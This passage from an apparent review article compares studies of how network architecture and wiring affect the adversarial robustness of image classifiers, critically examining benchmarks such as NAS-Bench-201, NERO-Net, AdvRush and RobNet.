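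Jung and colleagues hypothesise that stacked convolutions help robustness, and that a lone convolution from the cell's input to its output makes the network more sensitive. Passing the input to the output unchanged seemed harmless as long as the cell added it to the result of stacked convolutions.

The pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. Two convolutions can be placed on six edges in 15 ways, and six of those avoid both of the edges that the best designs avoid. If placement made no difference, about 40% of the top 20 designs would avoid those edges, but all 20 do. The cause is less certain. Stacking two convolutions in each cell gives the network 30 convolutions in a row, while placing them side by side gives it 15. Designs with equal parameter counts therefore differ in effective depth, and the benefit Jung and colleagues found for stacking could equally be a benefit of depth.

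The average also includes many tests with very small attacks. The four attacks and their sizes make 32 combinations, of which 11 use FGSM and 12 use an attack of 1/255 or smaller. The smallest, 0.1/255, is a tenth of one colour step. If all 32 count equally, 90% accuracy on the four tests at that size would add about 0.11 to a network's score. A score of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that the network classifies 40% of images correctly under an attack large enough to matter.

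Because the average includes such weak attacks, it also partly measures clean accuracy. Jung and colleagues matched the 408 designs on parameters but not on clean accuracy. Across all 6,466 ordinarily trained designs, Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.891 between clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. So some of the gap between 0.21 and 0.40 probably comes from designs that classify poorly even without an attack. Knowing how much is very important for judging whether topology affects the vulnerability of accurate networks, but the published range doesn't show it.

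### Accurate designs compared

A second experiment by Jung and colleagues gets closer to comparing networks of similar clean accuracy. They ran four search methods on the CIFAR-10 results, 100 times each, first looking for the design with the best clean accuracy and then for the one with the best accuracy under FGSM. Local search, which tries small changes to a design and keeps the ones that help, did best. Its average results are below, along with the best score among all 6,466 designs on each test. All attacks are at 1/255.

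| Test | Search on clean accuracy | Search on FGSM accuracy | Best of any design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.65% | 93.86% | 94.68% |
| FGSM | 63.95% | 69.10% | 69.24% |
| PGD | 41.17% | 48.27% | 58.85% |
| APGD | 18.74% | 23.18% | 54.02% |
| Square Attack | 69.59% | 69.47% | 73.61% |

Choosing a network with 0.8 points lower clean accuracy raised accuracy by about 5 points under FGSM, 7 under PGD and 4 under APGD, but did not raise it under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The other three search methods gave similar results, with gains of 2 to 5 points under APGD. Because these networks are all accurate and were trained the same way, a few points at 1/255 is a reasonable estimate of how much the choice of design affects robustness among accurate networks. The estimate covers design as a whole rather than topology alone, because the searches could choose cells of different sizes.

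The scores in the last column can't all belong to one design. Local search on clean accuracy almost always found the most accurate designs, but they averaged only 41% under PGD, where the best score is 59%. The designs it found by searching on FGSM accuracy are nearly the best possible under FGSM but score less than half of the best under APGD.

The design with the best APGD accuracy, 54%, is probably a much weaker classifier on clean images than the designs the searches found. Its clean accuracy must be at least 54%, but it needn't be much higher. Every search, whether on clean or FGSM accuracy, ended on average at a clean accuracy between 93.5% and 94.7%, and none got past 23.2% under APGD. Confirming this would require a search on APGD accuracy among the accurate designs. If this is right, the most robust designs in the space are little help to someone who also wants an accurate network.

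The table also shows how much the results depend on the attack. At the same perturbation size, accurate networks kept 41% accuracy under PGD and 19% under APGD. Jung and colleagues ran APGD for its default 100 steps, and their PGD was evidently much weaker.

Robust accuracy is also harder to predict than clean accuracy in this space. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, found that a single measurement on an untrained network can predict its clean accuracy fairly well, while predicting its robust accuracy required combining many measurements.

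### The same designs after adversarial training

Wu and colleagues trained all 6,466 designs on attacked images from the same three image sets, with three random seeds for each. They trained each network for 50 passes through the data, using 7-step PGD at 8/255 to generate the attacks. Each seed on each image set took about 34 hours on 350 graphics processors, so training all of the roughly 58,000 networks took about 107,000 processor hours. They then tested every network with FGSM and 20-step PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255. *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search, describes the result as a common evaluation framework for future work on robustness.

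The best design on CIFAR-10 reached 79.4% accuracy on clean images, 69.2% under PGD at 3/255 and 48.2% at 8/255. Many designs did far worse. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy under FGSM ranged from about 40% to 70%, which they take as proof that the choice of architecture is very important.

Their most informative result is a set of rank correlations between the two training methods. All attacks in this table use a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The figures for ordinary training come from the networks that Jung and colleagues attacked.

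| Orderings of the 6,466 designs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| After adversarial training: clean and PGD | 0.985 |
| After ordinary training: clean and PGD | 0.322 |
| After ordinary training: clean and FGSM | 0.891 |
| After ordinary training: FGSM and PGD | 0.487 |
| Clean accuracy after each training | 0.977 |
| FGSM accuracy after each training | 0.931 |
| PGD accuracy after each training | 0.382 |
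| Clean after ordinary training, PGD after adversarial training | 0.970 |

After adversarial training, the designs rank in almost the same order by clean accuracy as by PGD accuracy. Their ranking by clean accuracy after ordinary training is also similar. A designer who plans to use adversarial training but can only train candidates in the ordinary way should therefore compare them by clean accuracy (correlation of 0.970 with the ranking after adversarial training) rather than by PGD accuracy at 8/255 (0.382).

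Adversarial training seems to produce one general ranking of designs that holds for nearly every test. Wu and colleagues also measured the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and compression. At the highest severity, the designs' ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with their ranking under PGD for every kind of damage except contrast changes, where it was about −0.56. The rankings of these networks on the three image sets were also very similar. Jung and colleagues, by contrast, found that after ordinary training the rankings for different kinds of damage were mostly unrelated.

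### Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy

If robust accuracy follows clean accuracy this closely, design may affect robustness only by changing how well the network classifies. Another experiment by Wu and colleagues allows a rough check. They grouped the designs by how many of the six edges the cell drops, took the design with the highest robust accuracy in each group, and attacked it at many sizes. Dividing accuracy under PGD by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack.

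| Edges dropped | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.46% | 48.26% | 61% |
| 1 | 79.28% | 47.98% | 61% |
| 2 | 78.42% | 47.11% | 60% |
| 3 | 74.56% | 44.42% | 60% |
| 4 | 53.20% | 31.91% | 60% |

The sparsest design has 16 points less robust accuracy than the densest one, but both keep practically the same share of their clean accuracy under attack. At 3/255, that share is between 85% and 87% in all five groups. Earlier work had linked dense wiring to robustness, but in these five designs it improved robust accuracy only by raising clean accuracy.

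Five designs are a small sample, and each is the most robust of its group, which could have made their shares more alike. The shares vary a little more among designs that Wu and colleagues found by other methods. The share is also 60% for the designs that local search picked for clean accuracy, but it is 56% for those from AdvRush, a search method that aims for robust networks, and 64% for those from DARTS, a standard search method. The DARTS designs had a clean accuracy of only 33%, so their high share is not much of an advantage. Wiring may still change the share by a few points, and these results don't rule out a larger effect in a particular pair of designs.

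AdvRush reached 33.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, 14 points below random search on the same benchmark. Its settings may not have suited this space, as Dong and Yang suspect of some methods they tested. Even so, the comparison is a reason to be careful with claims that a search method finds robust designs when nobody has compared it with picking the best of a random sample.

Wu and colleagues used this experiment to check for gradient masking. Accuracy fell to zero at large attack sizes and PGD did more damage than FGSM, as expected without masking. The only warning sign was in the design with four dropped edges, where accuracy at 3/255 was 44.3% under Square Attack and 45.3% under PGD. A gradient-free attack that beats a gradient attack suggests some masking, but a one-point difference is too small to change the ranking much.

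### How much is left among the good designs

A correlation of 0.985 over 6,466 designs is possible even if the order of the best designs changes a lot, because the many poor designs are easy to rank. Wu and colleagues report that the clean and robust rankings agree well for the weaker designs and less well for the best ones. But the differences among the best designs are very small. On CIFAR-10, a local search on clean accuracy alone ended with designs that averaged 47.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. A search on PGD accuracy ended at 48.1%, and the best design in the space has 48.2%. Searching on robust accuracy does find more robust designs, as Wu and colleagues point out, but the gain is 0.1 to 0.3 points.

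Random search suggests that many designs come close to the best one. Each run looked up 150 evaluations and kept the design with the highest clean accuracy, and these designs averaged 47.0% under PGD. A researcher who trains 150 random designs from this space can therefore expect to come within about 1.2 points of the best one, a small gap compared with the 30-point spread under FGSM. Bad wiring can ruin a network, but among reasonably good designs the choice hardly matters once adversarial training is in use.

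The ten best designs after adversarial training use a 3×3 convolution on most edges. The main exception is edge 4, which runs from the cell's input to its output in the usual numbering, and where passing the signal on unchanged does best. Similarly, the 20 best designs with two convolutions in Jung and colleagues' study never put a convolution on that edge. Avoiding a convolution there is perhaps the only advice about wiring that holds after both kinds of training.

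A cell with five 3×3 convolutions has about 1.2 million weights, close to the maximum in this design space. That fits the finding of Mądry and colleagues that adversarial training benefits from larger networks. It also means that the ranking after adversarial training is partly a ranking by size. Wu and colleagues compared all the designs without matching parameter counts, so the spread in their results is an upper limit on what wiring alone contributes.

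### Why the two rankings disagree

The correlation of 0.382 between PGD accuracy after ordinary training and after adversarial training could be mostly a floor effect, as suggested earlier. Alternatively, the two kinds of robustness could be different properties, with different wiring favouring each.

There is good reason to believe the floor is real. APGD at 1/255 cut the accurate designs to about 20% accuracy, and an attack with eight times the perturbation limit would leave almost none. Most ordinarily trained networks outside this space also score about zero under PGD at 8/255. In Jung and colleagues' full results, the best design averaged only about 30% over FGSM and PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, compared with about 60% for the best design after adversarial training. Half of that 30% average comes from FGSM, which ordinarily trained networks resist much better than PGD.

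When accuracy under attack is near zero, the ranking can also place worse designs above better ones. The space includes a cell that drops every edge. No signal gets through it, so the network gives every image the same label and scores 10% on the ten equal classes of CIFAR-10 at any attack size. If the accurate designs score 0% or 1% under attack, this network ranks above them. Weak classifiers could have the same advantage to a lesser degree, which would help explain why clean accuracy and PGD accuracy correlate at only 0.322 after ordinary training.

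The order at 8/255 still contains some real information. If the two lists of 6,466 designs were unrelated, their rank correlation would almost always fall within 0.03 of zero, far from the observed 0.382. But the correlation can't show whether the order distinguishes among the accurate designs or only separates them from the poor ones.

FGSM has no such floor, and the two FGSM rankings agree at 0.931, which seems to favour the floor explanation. But the agreement may reflect only clean accuracy, not robustness, because FGSM accuracy after ordinary training mostly follows clean accuracy, and clean accuracy ranks the designs the same way after both trainings.

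Existing results could answer this, since both groups made theirs available for look-up and Jung and colleagues tested at sizes where ordinarily trained networks still differ. Someone could take the designs with a clean accuracy above, say, 90% after ordinary training and compare their ranking by APGD accuracy at 1/255 with their ranking under PGD at 8/255 after adversarial training. A high correlation would mean that wiring makes the same designs more robust in both cases and that 0.382 was mainly a floor effect. A low correlation would mean that the two kinds of robustness depend on different features of the design. The same data could be used to repeat the comparison of the 408 designs with equal parameter counts after adversarial training, with three seeds for each design instead of one.

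### What the frame leaves out

Valentim and colleagues object that studies which rely on adversarial training make it hard to isolate the architecture's contribution to robustness. The objection is fair when a study trains a new design differently from its rivals. It is weaker against Wu and colleagues, who trained every design with the same recipe, so no difference between their designs can come from the recipe alone. The benchmark of Jung and colleagues measures how fragile a design is without any defence, while that of Wu and colleagues measures how well adversarial training can protect it. Wiring could well affect how fragile an undefended network is but have almost no effect on how well adversarial training protects it.

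Both benchmarks are also limited by their design space, NAS-Bench-201, which holds nearly constant the two features that the theory and the small experiments on wiring supported most clearly: how a network reduces the resolution of its input, and how far it ignores the position of objects. Every network shrinks the image with the same residual blocks and averages each channel over the whole image at the end, and every cell uses operations that treat all positions alike. The designs differ only in how they combine small convolutions and averages between those fixed steps. Wu and colleagues note that their benchmark includes no transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. A small effect of wiring in this space is therefore weak evidence of a small effect in general, because the space excludes the changes most likely to produce a large one.

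## Searching for robust designs without adversarial training

NAS-Bench-201 varies only a small cell, so designs outside it could be much more robust. Several groups have searched larger spaces, mostly hoping to find a network that resists attack because of its structure alone.

### An early search

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, first measured how accuracy falls as an attack grows. They tested linear classifiers, small fully connected and convolutional networks, and large ImageNet networks. In every case, the accuracy lost to small FGSM attacks grew roughly in proportion to the attack size, ε.

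Their explanation starts from the scores that a classifier gives each class. The label changes when the attack closes the gap Δ between the two highest scores. If attacks on a given network close the gap at an average rate γ, the share of images that change label is about

$$P(\Delta \le \gamma\epsilon) \approx C\gamma\epsilon$$

where C measures how common near-ties are. Every network they tested had some images on which the top two scores were almost equal. On this account, structure can't remove the loss of accuracy at small ε, but it can change the slope Cγ, and so can training.

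One result suggested that structure changes the slope a good deal. At ε = 0.2/255, NASNet-A, an ordinarily trained ImageNet network found by architecture search, lost less accuracy than two other networks that were adversarially trained. Cubuk and colleagues therefore ran their own search on CIFAR-10 using reinforcement learning. A controller program proposed a cell. A small "child" network built from that cell then trained for 10 passes through the data, and its FGSM accuracy at 8/255 became the controller's reward.

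This search doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because half of the images in every training batch were adversarial, so a cell was rewarded for learning well from attacked images. The results still show how much designs differ. Across 9,360 child networks, FGSM accuracy correlated strongly with clean accuracy but only weakly with the number of parameters. Among the networks with more than 85% clean accuracy, FGSM accuracy spanned 22 points, but the standard deviation was only 2.6 points, so most were close together and a few extreme designs account for the wide range.

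In a second experiment, the children trained on PGD images. After longer training, the winning design reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 50.1% under PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD was 17 points higher than that of a design found by searching on clean accuracy, and it was smaller (3.5 million parameters against 4.9 million). Wu and colleagues found a gap of only 0.1 to 0.3 points between searching on clean and on robust accuracy. The larger search space may explain part of the difference, and so may the test, which predates AutoAttack by more than two years. The 17-point gap remains tentative until someone repeats the comparison with a stronger attack.

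### Searched designs against hand-made ones

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether a network's topology can make it robust without adversarial training. They compared five hand-designed networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169 and VGG-16) with designs from earlier searches for clean accuracy, such as DARTS, P-DARTS and NSGA-Net. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Flowers-102, a small set of flower photographs. All attacks used ε = 8/255. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each group. For ImageNet, an image counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five predictions.

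| Images | Attack | Hand-made | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 50–54% | 52–66% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10 steps | 20–26% | 3–11% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 17–23% | 25–35% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 10 steps | 4–7% | 2–3% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 33–62% | 48–60% |
| ImageNet | PGD, 10 steps | 2–10% | 3–6% |
| Flowers-102 | FGSM | 54–72% | 40–64% |
| Flowers-102 | PGD, 10 steps | 11–28% | 3–19% |

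Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that searched designs are more robust than hand-made ones to simple attacks on small datasets, but less robust to strong attacks and on larger or harder tasks. They take this as evidence that robustness depends significantly on topology.

The CIFAR results support the first half of that conclusion only if FGSM counts as a test of robustness, since the order reverses under PGD. The ImageNet result is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the two DenseNets, which did best under PGD. ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which are also hand-made, did worse than every searched design under both FGSM and PGD.

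The hand-made networks' PGD scores on CIFAR-10, 20% or more, are also surprisingly high for ordinary training. Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) offer a likely reason in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*. Many networks expect images normalised by subtracting the average colour value and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes any change to the image about four times larger. If a tester applies the 8/255 limit after normalisation instead of before it, the limit on changes to the original image is only about 2/255.

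When they attacked several NSGA-Net models both ways, a 10-step attack left at most 0.16% accuracy with the limit on the original image and up to 12.7% with the limit after normalisation. The NSGA-Net model that Devaguptapu and colleagues tested scored 11.1%, which fits the second procedure much better. This doesn't prove that they used it, but I'd treat their PGD column as a test at roughly 2/255. That would make the column more useful, because networks still differ at that perturbation size.

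A harder problem is that the two groups of networks don't overlap in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the hand-made networks scored between 93.5% and 94.8%, and the searched ones between 96.9% and 97.9%. Across all ten networks, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and PGD accuracy is about −0.82. Training differed too, since Devaguptapu and colleagues used published weights for some networks and trained others until they matched their published accuracy. Searched designs are usually trained for a long time (600 passes through the training data for DARTS), and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability keeps rising late in ordinary training. Because wiring, training and accuracy all differ between the groups, we can't tell from this comparison which one matters.

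Their experiment with random designs is better controlled. They drew cells at random from the DARTS search space, built networks of the usual 20 cells and trained them with the standard DARTS recipe. They also built ensembles of several small networks of random cells, with 20 cells in total and a small extra network to combine their outputs.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
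| DARTS, found by search | 97.0% | 7.1% |
| Random cells (average of four) | 95.6% | 14.5% |
| Ensemble of random cells (average of four) | 93.8% | 21.7% |

Devaguptapu and colleagues infer that the search space isn't the source of the vulnerability and that better search methods could find robust designs in it. They may be right, but each gain in robustness came with a loss of clean accuracy, much as in the benchmark of Jung and colleagues. Each member of an ensemble also trains for fewer passes, because the members share the 600 passes. So the results fit a trade-off between accuracy and robustness at least as well as they fit a benefit from particular wiring.

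### Choosing what to search for

A search for robust designs needs a score that is quick to compute for hundreds or thousands of candidates. In *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) added each candidate's accuracy on clean images to its accuracy on 2,812 ready-made adversarial images that had fooled other networks. Their best design, which they call inherently robust, misclassified 18% of the clean images and 42% of the adversarial ones. The networks from two other search methods, which they adapted to use the same score, misclassified 75% and 82% of the adversarial images.

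Resisting images built to fool a ResNet is weak evidence of robustness. Those images exploit the ResNet's mistakes, and a network with unusual wiring, such as this one with fully connected layers between its convolutions, may make different mistakes. An attacker who knows the new network would compute new images for it.

Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, scored designs by the curvature of the loss instead. Their search penalised a design if its input gradient changed a lot when the image changed slightly, because a curved loss can rise faster than the gradient predicts. The search used no adversarial training. The resulting design had 55.91% accuracy under FGSM after ordinary training, and 50.05% under AutoAttack after adversarial training, the best of the seven designs they compared.

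The penalty seems to have contributed little of that robustness. *AdvRush* also reports the same search run for the same number of passes without the penalty. After adversarial training, the design found without the penalty had 52.03% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 53.07% for the design found with it. Clean accuracy differed more, at 84.01% without the penalty and 87.30% with it. Together with the method's poor results in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, this suggests that much of the method's success comes from the DARTS search space.

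### How NERO-Net works

Valentim and colleagues designed NERO-Net to work without ready-made adversarial images or adversarial training. It is an evolutionary search that repeatedly makes altered copies of a network design and keeps the best. They ran the search five times, each for 100 generations of four copies, or 400 evaluations per run. The search started from NSGA-Net because earlier tests had shown it had some resistance to the FGSM attack.

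A design is a list of up to 30 processing units, followed by up to five fully connected layers and an output layer. Most units are a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 convolution. The others reduce the image's resolution by pooling. Evolution sets the number of filters, the activation function and the type of pooling.

NERO-Net allows freer connections than NAS-Bench-201. Each unit can take its input from any of the five units before it. An earlier version of the method always connected each layer to the one immediately before it. NERO-Net drops that rule, so a signal can bypass a unit. If a change leaves a unit's output unused, the program connects that output to a randomly chosen later unit.

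Candidates trained on unaltered images for 10 to 30 minutes each. The search scored them by

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \times A}{C + \beta^2 A}, \qquad \beta = 4$$

where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that survive FGSM at 8/255. This is a weighted harmonic mean, so a very low value of either quantity drags the whole score down. Raising C or A by one point helps equally when A is a quarter of C. Below that, FGSM accuracy counts for more, and above it clean accuracy does. For a design with 87% clean accuracy, a point of FGSM accuracy is worth almost five points of clean accuracy when A is 10%, but less than half a point when A is 33%. Each run used clean accuracy alone until the average candidate reached 80%, so that evolution had decent classifiers to work with.

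The formula can score a useless network above an accurate one. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has C = 10% and may have A = 100%, for a score of 0.106, while an accurate network whose accuracy falls to zero under FGSM scores 0. Valentim and colleagues therefore penalise any network that assigns more than 90% of images to one class, or whose loss becomes infinite or undefined in training, and skip the attack on it.

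The same arithmetic shows why the search couldn't use PGD. After full ordinary training, the final NERO-Net design has C = 93.47% and A = 0.13% under 20-step PGD. Its score would be about 0.02, a fifth of the one-label network's.

The search evolved the optimiser, learning rate and batch size along with the structure, so a candidate's score partly reflects its training settings. The later comparison with NSGA-Net used the same training settings for both, which removed this complication.

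### What the winning design achieved

The best candidate had 13 convolutional units, 7 pooling units and 4 fully connected layers before the output. Some of its connections jump across a reduction in resolution, which conventional designs rarely allow. Five of the seven pooling units average their inputs, an operation that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved shrinks the input gradient at initialisation. But if the search had chosen between average and maximum pooling at random, five or more averages would occur about 23% of the time, so the count does not show that the evolutionary search was exploiting this effect.

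During the search, this design reached 87.49% clean accuracy, and it still correctly classified 33.25% of those correctly classified images after an FGSM attack. With 350 passes of ordinary training, the figures rose to 93.47% and 47.88%. Valentim and colleagues say this suggests inherent architectural robustness, but that calling the network robust would be misleading because PGD defeats it almost completely. They report no AutoAttack result for the ordinarily trained version, but that stronger test would almost certainly reduce its accuracy to zero.

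Tests by Valentim and colleagues in 2022 show that resistance to FGSM is easy to overcome. When they repeated FGSM from ten random starting points near each image, accuracy fell from 35.08% to 9.28% for one NSGA-Net model and from 28.85% to 11.03% for a hand-designed wide residual network. An attack that took 50 small steps reduced accuracy to 0% for all six networks they tested.

A search that rewards FGSM accuracy can therefore favour designs whose gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the best attack, which is a mild form of gradient masking. The designs it favours don't necessarily require a larger change to an image before they mislabel it.

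There is some evidence that NERO-Net's design does more than that. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, PGD left the ordinarily trained NERO-Net with about 8% accuracy over the whole test set, and NSGA-Net with 0.3%. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of this size changes each by about 2.3/255, much less than in the attack at 8/255, so it is less likely to reduce every network's accuracy to zero.

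DENSER, an evolved network from the same line of work, did better still in the 2022 tests. It kept 18.10% accuracy under the strongest L2 attack, while the five other networks kept at most 0.21%. Its accuracy was still falling as the attack ran longer, from 30.76% at 10 steps to 21.76% at 100, so part of its advantage may be due to stopping the attack too early. The obvious next test is to measure, for each design, the smallest change to each input that flips its predicted label. Nobody in this line of work has reported this for NERO-Net.

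### The same design after adversarial training

Valentim and colleagues report that, after adversarial training, NERO-Net still correctly classified under AutoAttack 40% of the images it had classified correctly without an attack, or 33.96% of the whole test set. Mok and colleagues trained several well-known designs in nearly the same way, using 7-step PGD at 8/255 for 200 epochs with the same learning rate schedule. The table gives percentages of all test images.

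| Design | Parameters | Ordinary training: FGSM | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERO-Net | 26.7 million | 44.76% | 84.08% | 33.96% |
| NSGA-Net | 3.4 million | 37.97% | 84.89% | about 40% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 50.71% | 84.09% | 43.22% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 45.51% | 85.95% | 47.46% |
| RobNet-free | 5.6 million | 36.99% | 85.00% | 48.56% |
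| P-DARTS | 3.4 million | 54.51% | 85.37% | 48.52% |
| AdvRush | 4.2 million | 55.91% | 87.30% | 50.05% |

ResNet-18 is the best comparison because its clean accuracy after adversarial training is within 0.01 points of NERO-Net's. ResNet-18 is 9 points more robust, with less than half the parameters. It also did better under FGSM after ordinary training, which is the measure NERO-Net's search optimised. The two groups ran their own training and attacks, so small differences mean little, but a 9-point gap is large enough to matter.

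The adversarial training recipe may not have suited a network as large as NERO-Net, as Valentim and colleagues suspect, but size alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues is larger, yet it kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD after the same kind of training, compared with about 37.6% for NERO-Net. A tuned recipe might still close some of the gap. Valentim and colleagues regard NERO-Net's lead over NSGA-Net under L2 attacks as compensation for the shortfall.

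The table also bears on whether FGSM accuracy after ordinary training is a useful search target. RobNet-free has the lowest FGSM score of the seven and the second-highest AutoAttack score. AdvRush's supplementary results allow a closer comparison, because they include twelve designs from one search space that were all trained the same way. Across these designs, the rank correlation between FGSM accuracy after ordinary training and PGD accuracy after adversarial training is about 0.73. Clean accuracy after ordinary training has a correlation of about 0.80 with the same PGD accuracy, so the attack added no predictive value. Among the six designs that were most robust after adversarial training, the correlation for FGSM accuracy was close to zero (about −0.09).

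## Dense wiring in 1,000 sampled networks

Adversarially training every candidate, as Wu and colleagues did, is the most direct way to learn which designs adversarial training can protect, but it takes a lot of computation. In *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), Guo, Yang and colleagues instead adversarially trained one large network that contained all their candidates, then tested 1,000 networks sampled from it. They concluded that densely connected networks are more robust, and used that finding to design a family of networks called RobNets.

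### One network containing every candidate

Each candidate is a stack of copies of one cell. The cell takes the outputs of the previous two cells as inputs and has four intermediate nodes. Each node can receive both inputs and the output of every earlier node, which makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 edges. An edge can carry a 3×3 separable convolution, an unchanged copy of the signal, both, or neither. A separable convolution filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels, which takes far fewer weights than an ordinary convolution. Four options on each of 14 edges give about 268 million possible cells.

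Guo and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. They built a supernet, a network whose cells had all 28 possible connections (14 edges × 2 operations).
2. For each batch of training images, they switched off a random set of connections, attacked the images with 7-step PGD, and updated the remaining sub-network on the attacked images.
3. They drew 1,000 sub-networks at random, each of which inherited its weights from the supernet.
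4. They fine-tuned each sub-network, which here meant 3 more passes of adversarial training.
5. They measured each one's accuracy on validation images under PGD.

Training a network from scratch took 200 passes through the data, more than 60 times as much computation as fine-tuning a candidate. Fine-tuning also raised robust accuracy considerably, because the supernet's weights are a compromise among all the candidates. The 1,000 sub-networks averaged 50.3% robust accuracy. Most were near that figure, but a minority did much worse.

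### What the robust designs had in common

Guo and colleagues define a cell's architecture density as

$$D = \frac{\text{connections present}}{\text{connections possible}}$$

In their space, density is the number of convolutions and copies divided by 28. A cell with 10 convolutions and 8 copies has the same density (18/28 ≈ 0.64) as a cell with 14 convolutions and 4 copies, although the second has 40% more convolutions.

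They trained a linear classifier to separate the 300 most robust designs from the 300 least robust, leaving out the 400 in between. Its only input was which of the 28 possible connections each cell had. It added up a coefficient for each connection present and compared the total with a threshold. It classified 98.7% of the 600 designs correctly, and nearly all its coefficients were positive, so adding almost any connection made it more likely to label a cell robust. Across all 1,000 designs, robust accuracy also rose with density.

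The classifier's 98.7% accuracy was measured on the same designs it was trained on, but memorisation can't explain the result, because 28 coefficients are far too few to fit 600 arbitrary labels. Leaving out the middle 400 designs matters more, because it makes the task much easier than predicting the robustness of a typical design.

Guo and colleagues also compared cells with similar numbers of convolutions, sampling 100 with fewer than 7, 100 with 8 to 10, and 100 with more than 11. In the two groups with the fewest convolutions, robust accuracy was higher when more of the convolutions sat on direct edges, which join consecutive nodes, than on skip edges, which jump over at least one node. Convolutions on direct edges follow one another, so they make the network deeper. Among Jung and colleagues' equal-sized designs, the best also stacked their convolutions.

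The pattern was not clear in the largest group. Guo and colleagues suggest that dense wiring matters more there. A simpler explanation is that a cell with at least 12 of the 14 possible convolutions has at most two edges without one, so the share of convolutions on direct edges can hardly vary.

### Density or capacity

In this space, denser cells also tend to have more capacity, meaning more weights available to fit the data. Copies have no weights, so nearly all of a cell's weights are in its convolutions. If the sampling kept each connection independently and with the same probability, the correlation between density and the number of convolutions would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Mądry and colleagues had already found that adversarial training works better on networks with more capacity.

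Guo and colleagues report clear boundaries between the robust accuracies of the small, medium and large groups, which suggests that capacity had a strong effect. A survey by Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists capacity and dense wiring as separate influences on robustness but does not note that they rise together in RobNet's space.

The coefficients for the copies are the best evidence that density does more than add convolutions. Half of the 28 coefficients belong to copies, and nearly all 28 are positive, so most of the copies must have helped. The classifier fitted all the coefficients together, so this benefit isn't just a side effect of having more convolutions.

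Weight sharing could also explain that benefit. Guo and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that sub-networks with shared weights rank in nearly the same order as networks trained separately. That evidence concerned accuracy in general, and they didn't train a sample of their designs from scratch to check the order for robust accuracy. The shared weights have to suit typical sub-networks, which have around half the connections if the sampling is even. A very sparse sub-network receives weaker signals than the weights are suited to, and may look worse after 3 passes than it would after 200.

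Some sparse cells are also broken because at least one node receives no input. If the sampling kept each connection with probability one half, about 8% of cells would have this fault, and each such node would leave a quarter of the cell's output blank. This could account for some of the least robust networks, and it would create a correlation between density and robustness even if extra connections did not make a working cell more robust.

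Training with less computation doesn't necessarily change how designs rank. *RobArch* (2023) compared three ImageNet designs after fast and standard adversarial training. The order was the same, and the gaps between neighbouring designs were similar (6.2 and 3.3 points with fast training, 6.0 and 2.5 with standard). But those designs were several points apart and didn't share weights, so the result is weak evidence about the 1,000 sub-networks, which mostly scored near 50%.

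### The final designs

To choose their final cells, Guo and colleagues discarded cells with a density below 0.5 or too few convolutions on direct edges. They sampled 50 of the remaining cells at each size, fine-tuned them and kept the best, which gave RobNet-small, RobNet-medium and RobNet-large. RobNet-large-v2 uses the same cell as RobNet-large but has more channels and more cells. They chose RobNet-free, whose cells can all differ, from 300 samples using an indicator based on how signals flow through the network.

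They then trained these designs and several hand-made ones from scratch on CIFAR-10, using the same adversarial training. The attack in this table is 100-step PGD at 8/255.

| Design | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 78.38% | 45.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 86.43% | 46.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 82.72% | 47.46% |
| RobNet-small | 4.4 million | 78.05% | 48.07% |
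| RobNet-large | 6.9 million | 78.57% | 49.24% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.4 million | 85.69% | 50.26% |
| RobNet-free | 5.5 million | 82.79% | 52.57% |

The headline gain of 5.1 points is RobNet-free's lead over DenseNet-121, the best hand-made design. Guo and colleagues chose RobNet-free without using the density rule. RobNet-large, which had to pass that rule, leads DenseNet-121 by 1.8 points at the same size, but its clean accuracy is 4 points lower. Guo and colleagues didn't train any sparse cells from scratch for comparison, so the final results can't show whether density caused the gains.

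RobNet-large-v2 uses the same cell as RobNet-large and has nearly five times as many parameters. The extra parameters added 7 points of clean accuracy but only 1 point of robust accuracy.

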